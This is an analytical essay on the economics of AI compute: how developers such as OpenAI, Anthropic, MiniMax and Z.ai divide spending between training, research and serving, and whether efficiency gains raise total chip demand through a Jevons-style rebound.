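Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. For the two Chinese companies' pretraining, the estimate assumes 15 to 35 per cent utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on their chips costs about $1.6 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $3.7 million at 15 per cent. The estimate includes models released up to a quarter after the spending period, because companies pay for research months before a release.

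The MiniMax figure is the weakest. It includes a guess of between $5 million and $51 million for Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute MiniMax did not disclose. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. Epoch AI gives MiniMax's research compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, which can't be right if the twelve-month total was $141 million. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. Z.ai's research total leaves out hardware the company owns, so Z.ai's true share is probably a little lower.

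All three figures measure spending, which understates final runs' share of computation because experiments leave chips idle more often. The figures also cover only three companies, and the OpenAI estimate predates the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. Correcting for these problems would not make final runs the main expense.

OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million. Halving that would have saved $240 million, or about 5 per cent of its spending on research compute. The same change would have saved MiniMax 11 per cent and Z.ai 6 per cent.

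Better methods can save more than this, because many experiments are small training runs that also need less compute. If every kind of research compute had become twice as productive, OpenAI could have done the same research for $2.5 billion. Instead it spent more on research in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus gives two figures that help to split its compute: the total bill for compute and infrastructure, and the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. It manages its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and serving. Tom's Hardware estimated the rest:

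| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving customers, share of compute | at most 44% | at most 27% | one figure divided by the other |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | reporter's estimate |
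| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | reporter's estimate |

The 27 per cent is an upper limit, presumably because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. The last row covers more than training because it includes Anthropic employees' own use of Claude, which is inference. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of about 25 per cent for paying customers, which is consistent with the upper limit but may come from the same filing.

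Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, while its cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold, so each dollar spent on serving brought in about six times as much revenue. Better efficiency explains part of this, and higher margins probably explain part too. Spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Anthropic did not set aside what it saved on serving, although it also had investors' money to spend.

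Other companies divide their compute very differently:

| Company and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.7 billion | about 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |

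Epoch AI took the Anthropic row from press reports, which add up to $6.8 billion. Anthropic's draft prospectus later gave $7.3 billion for the year, according to a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes. The OpenAI row follows from an Epoch AI estimate that a quarter of the company's 2024 compute spending went to inference, which Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*.

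That estimate may be too low. *Am I meant to be impressed*, published on Where's Your Ed At by a commentator with his own sources, puts OpenAI's inference bill from Microsoft at $1.47 billion for the last quarter of 2024 alone and $3.65 billion for the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures. If they are right, the quarterly bill grew 2.5-fold in nine months.

Anthropic's compute spending jumped again in the third quarter of 2026, to $9.9 billion, more than in the whole first half. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts the increase over a year earlier at 382 per cent. About half of the total, $5.0 billion, went on compute rented at short notice, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Spending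 therefore rose faster than the number of chips. Revenue per dollar of compute, which had climbed from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, fell to about $1.70.

Over a longer period, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026).

### The rebound argument

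In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's use of coal, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Many people expect efficiency gains in AI to raise the use of compute in the same way. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the combination of cheaper compute and rising total spending on it as a "classic Jevons Paradox".

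The argument depends on elasticity, written ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If a 1 per cent fall in price raises use by about 1.3 per cent, ε is 1.3. With a constant elasticity, use varies as p^(−ε), where p is the price of a fixed amount of work by a model. Spending is price times use, so

spending ∝ p^(1−ε)

If the price falls to a third and ε is 1.3, use rises about 4.2-fold and spending rises by 3^0.3, or about 39 per cent. Spending grows only when ε is above 1:

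| Elasticity | Use after the price falls to a third | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.2 times | 28% lower |
| 1.0 | 3 times | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 4.2 times | 39% higher |
| 2.0 | 9 times | 3 times |

If the price falls because of better methods and chip-hours cost the same as before, the last column also gives the change in chip-hours. An elasticity of 0.7 would more than double the use of AI but still leave more than a quarter of the chips idle.

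The compute used for serving models depends on how much customers' usage responds to price, but for training the buyer is the developer. After DeepSeek's cheap models alarmed investors in January 2025, Amodei argued that more intelligent models are so valuable that companies spend everything they save through better methods on training stronger ones, up to the limit of their funds.

His claim holds under a fairly mild assumption. Suppose every extra 1 per cent of effective compute is worth $10 million to a developer, however much it already has. The developer enlarges its run until another 1 per cent costs $10 million, which happens when the run costs $1 billion. If better methods then triple the effective compute that each dollar buys, another 1 per cent still costs $10 million at a budget of $1 billion. The developer therefore keeps spending $1 billion and gets three times the effective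 compute, so the elasticity is exactly 1.

Spending rises only if each further per cent becomes more valuable as models improve, for example because better models attract more paying customers. If stronger models added less and less revenue, the best budget would shrink. Anthropic's accounts fit the first case so far, since its revenue has grown much faster than its compute.

### Prices, chips and use in 2026

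Using models got cheaper in 2026, while renting chips got more expensive. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25 per cent. Patel reports that short-notice rental prices for compute had risen more than 40 per cent from their February low. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the short-notice price. If better methods had left many chips idle, owners would have had to cut rents.

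Chip sales, which are growing 2.5-fold a year, suggest the same. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, at 2 million H100 equivalents, double the previous quarter. Those shipments equal about an eighth of all the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025.

Revenue is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an estimate of $345 billion for the whole AI industry in October, 4.2 times the figure a year earlier.

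These figures show that demand for chips grew despite the savings, but not how much of that growth the savings caused. Morningstar's estimate implies that the price of a fixed level of performance fell roughly sixfold a year. If that alone had caused the 4.2-fold growth in revenue, the elasticity ε would be about 1.8. The true figure could be much lower, because models also became able to do new work, which would have attracted customers even if prices hadn't fallen. It could also be higher, because many customers moved to newer, more expensive models and did not get the full price cut.

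Coding agents are the clearest example of new work. On 31 July, OpenAI announced that its agent Codex accounted for 63.3 per cent of enterprise customers' tokens, although only 17.3 per cent of enterprise users used it. The average Codex user consumed about ten times as many tokens in Codex as a typical enterprise user consumed in everything else. Among individual subscribers and free users, the ratio was about 28. A modest rise in the number of people using agents can therefore cancel a large saving in compute per token.

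### Customers' budgets

Some customers have begun to limit their AI spending. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and then capped use at $1,500 per employee per month. Walmart also introduced caps. *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a short-lived craze for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, after which companies watched their spending more closely and set limits for engineers. Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models, have pushed staff towards their own tools, which shifts demand to other models but doesn't necessarily reduce it.

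New customers are also arriving more slowly. Ramp, a payments company, tracks 85,000 business customers, and the share paying for Anthropic's services, 45 per cent, has barely grown since July. Existing customers have more than made up for this so far. Those who bought from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later.

Spending now seems to be growing more slowly than use. Codex's daily use rose tenfold in under three months from early August, far faster than the industry's revenue, though one fast-growing product is a poor guide to the whole market. Some of this gap is normal when prices fall. If a task costs 40 per cent less, a customer has to run 67 per cent more tasks to spend the same amount. The rebound therefore fails only if spending itself falls.

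A customer who has reached a spending cap has a price elasticity of 1. An Uber engineer who has reached the cap of $1,500 a month, for example, can do more with a cheaper model but can't spend more on it. If most large customers worked under binding caps, each price cut would raise use and leave spending unchanged. The number of chips used for serving would then grow only through new customers and higher caps.

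### When the rebound would stop

The rebound is strong now partly because chips are scarce. Anthropic can't meet all its customers' demand and puts its capacity wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Chips freed by a better method can therefore be put to other work immediately. Once supply catches up, developers would have to find new uses for the freed chips, probably by cutting prices.

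Customers could also run out of work worth paying for. A senior Uber executive questioned whether rising token use was producing features that customers valued. If people still have to check what agents write, the number of checkers limits how much output a company can use. A price elasticity of 0.7 would then be plausible, and a threefold price fall each year would cut spending by 28 per cent a year. Total spending would still grow if new customers and new abilities raised demand at any given price by more than 39 per cent a year. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, but a mature market might not.

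Developers would stop putting savings into larger training runs if stronger models no longer earned enough extra revenue. This could happen because scale stopped producing useful gains, or because cheap rivals copied each gain before the developer recovered its cost. A developer short of money might also keep the savings as cash. A legal cap on research compute would stop developers from spending the savings on more research, but could lead them to use the chips for serving models instead.

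### What a shift towards serving would do

Patel doubts that companies want to use a growing share of their compute for inference. He thinks they sell inference to persuade investors to fund the next model, and that a company using most of its compute to serve customers would be admitting that progress had stalled. He still thinks the share is rising, and it probably has risen at OpenAI. Anthropic's share fell between early 2025 and early 2026, but the company was short of capacity, so customers might have bought more inference if it had been available.

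A growing serving share slows research less than it may seem to when total compute is growing quickly. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute, 27 of them for serving, and the total grows fourfold in a year:

| Serving share after a year | Serving compute | Everything else | Growth of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 108 | 292 | 4 times |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 2.7 times |
| 75% | 300 | 100 | 1.4 times |

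Demand per company rises fourfold in every row. Research compute would shrink only if serving took more than 82 per cent of the total.

Demand per training run could keep rising for some years even in the middle row. If final runs start at 10 per cent of research compute and grow fivefold a year while research compute grows 2.7-fold, they would use all of it in just under four years. Their growth would slow before then, because the company would have to give up experiments to sustain it. A company whose models are heavily used also has more reason to train a smaller model for longer.

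The compute used to serve a model can grow with its number of customers, but the model needs to be trained only once. Companies that never train frontier models also buy chips to run open ones. The industry's total demand for chips could therefore keep growing after the compute used for training levels off, but demand for text and expert work would not grow with it, because answering customers doesn't require more of either.

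The compute needed for a given level of ability is harder to state when a model can reach the same score with less training and longer answers. In an invented example, one model takes 10 units of compute to train and 1 unit per million answers, while another takes 4 units to train and 3 per million answers. The second needs less compute in total up to 3 million answers and more beyond that. Comparing only the training runs would make it look 2.5 times as efficient, however much it was used.
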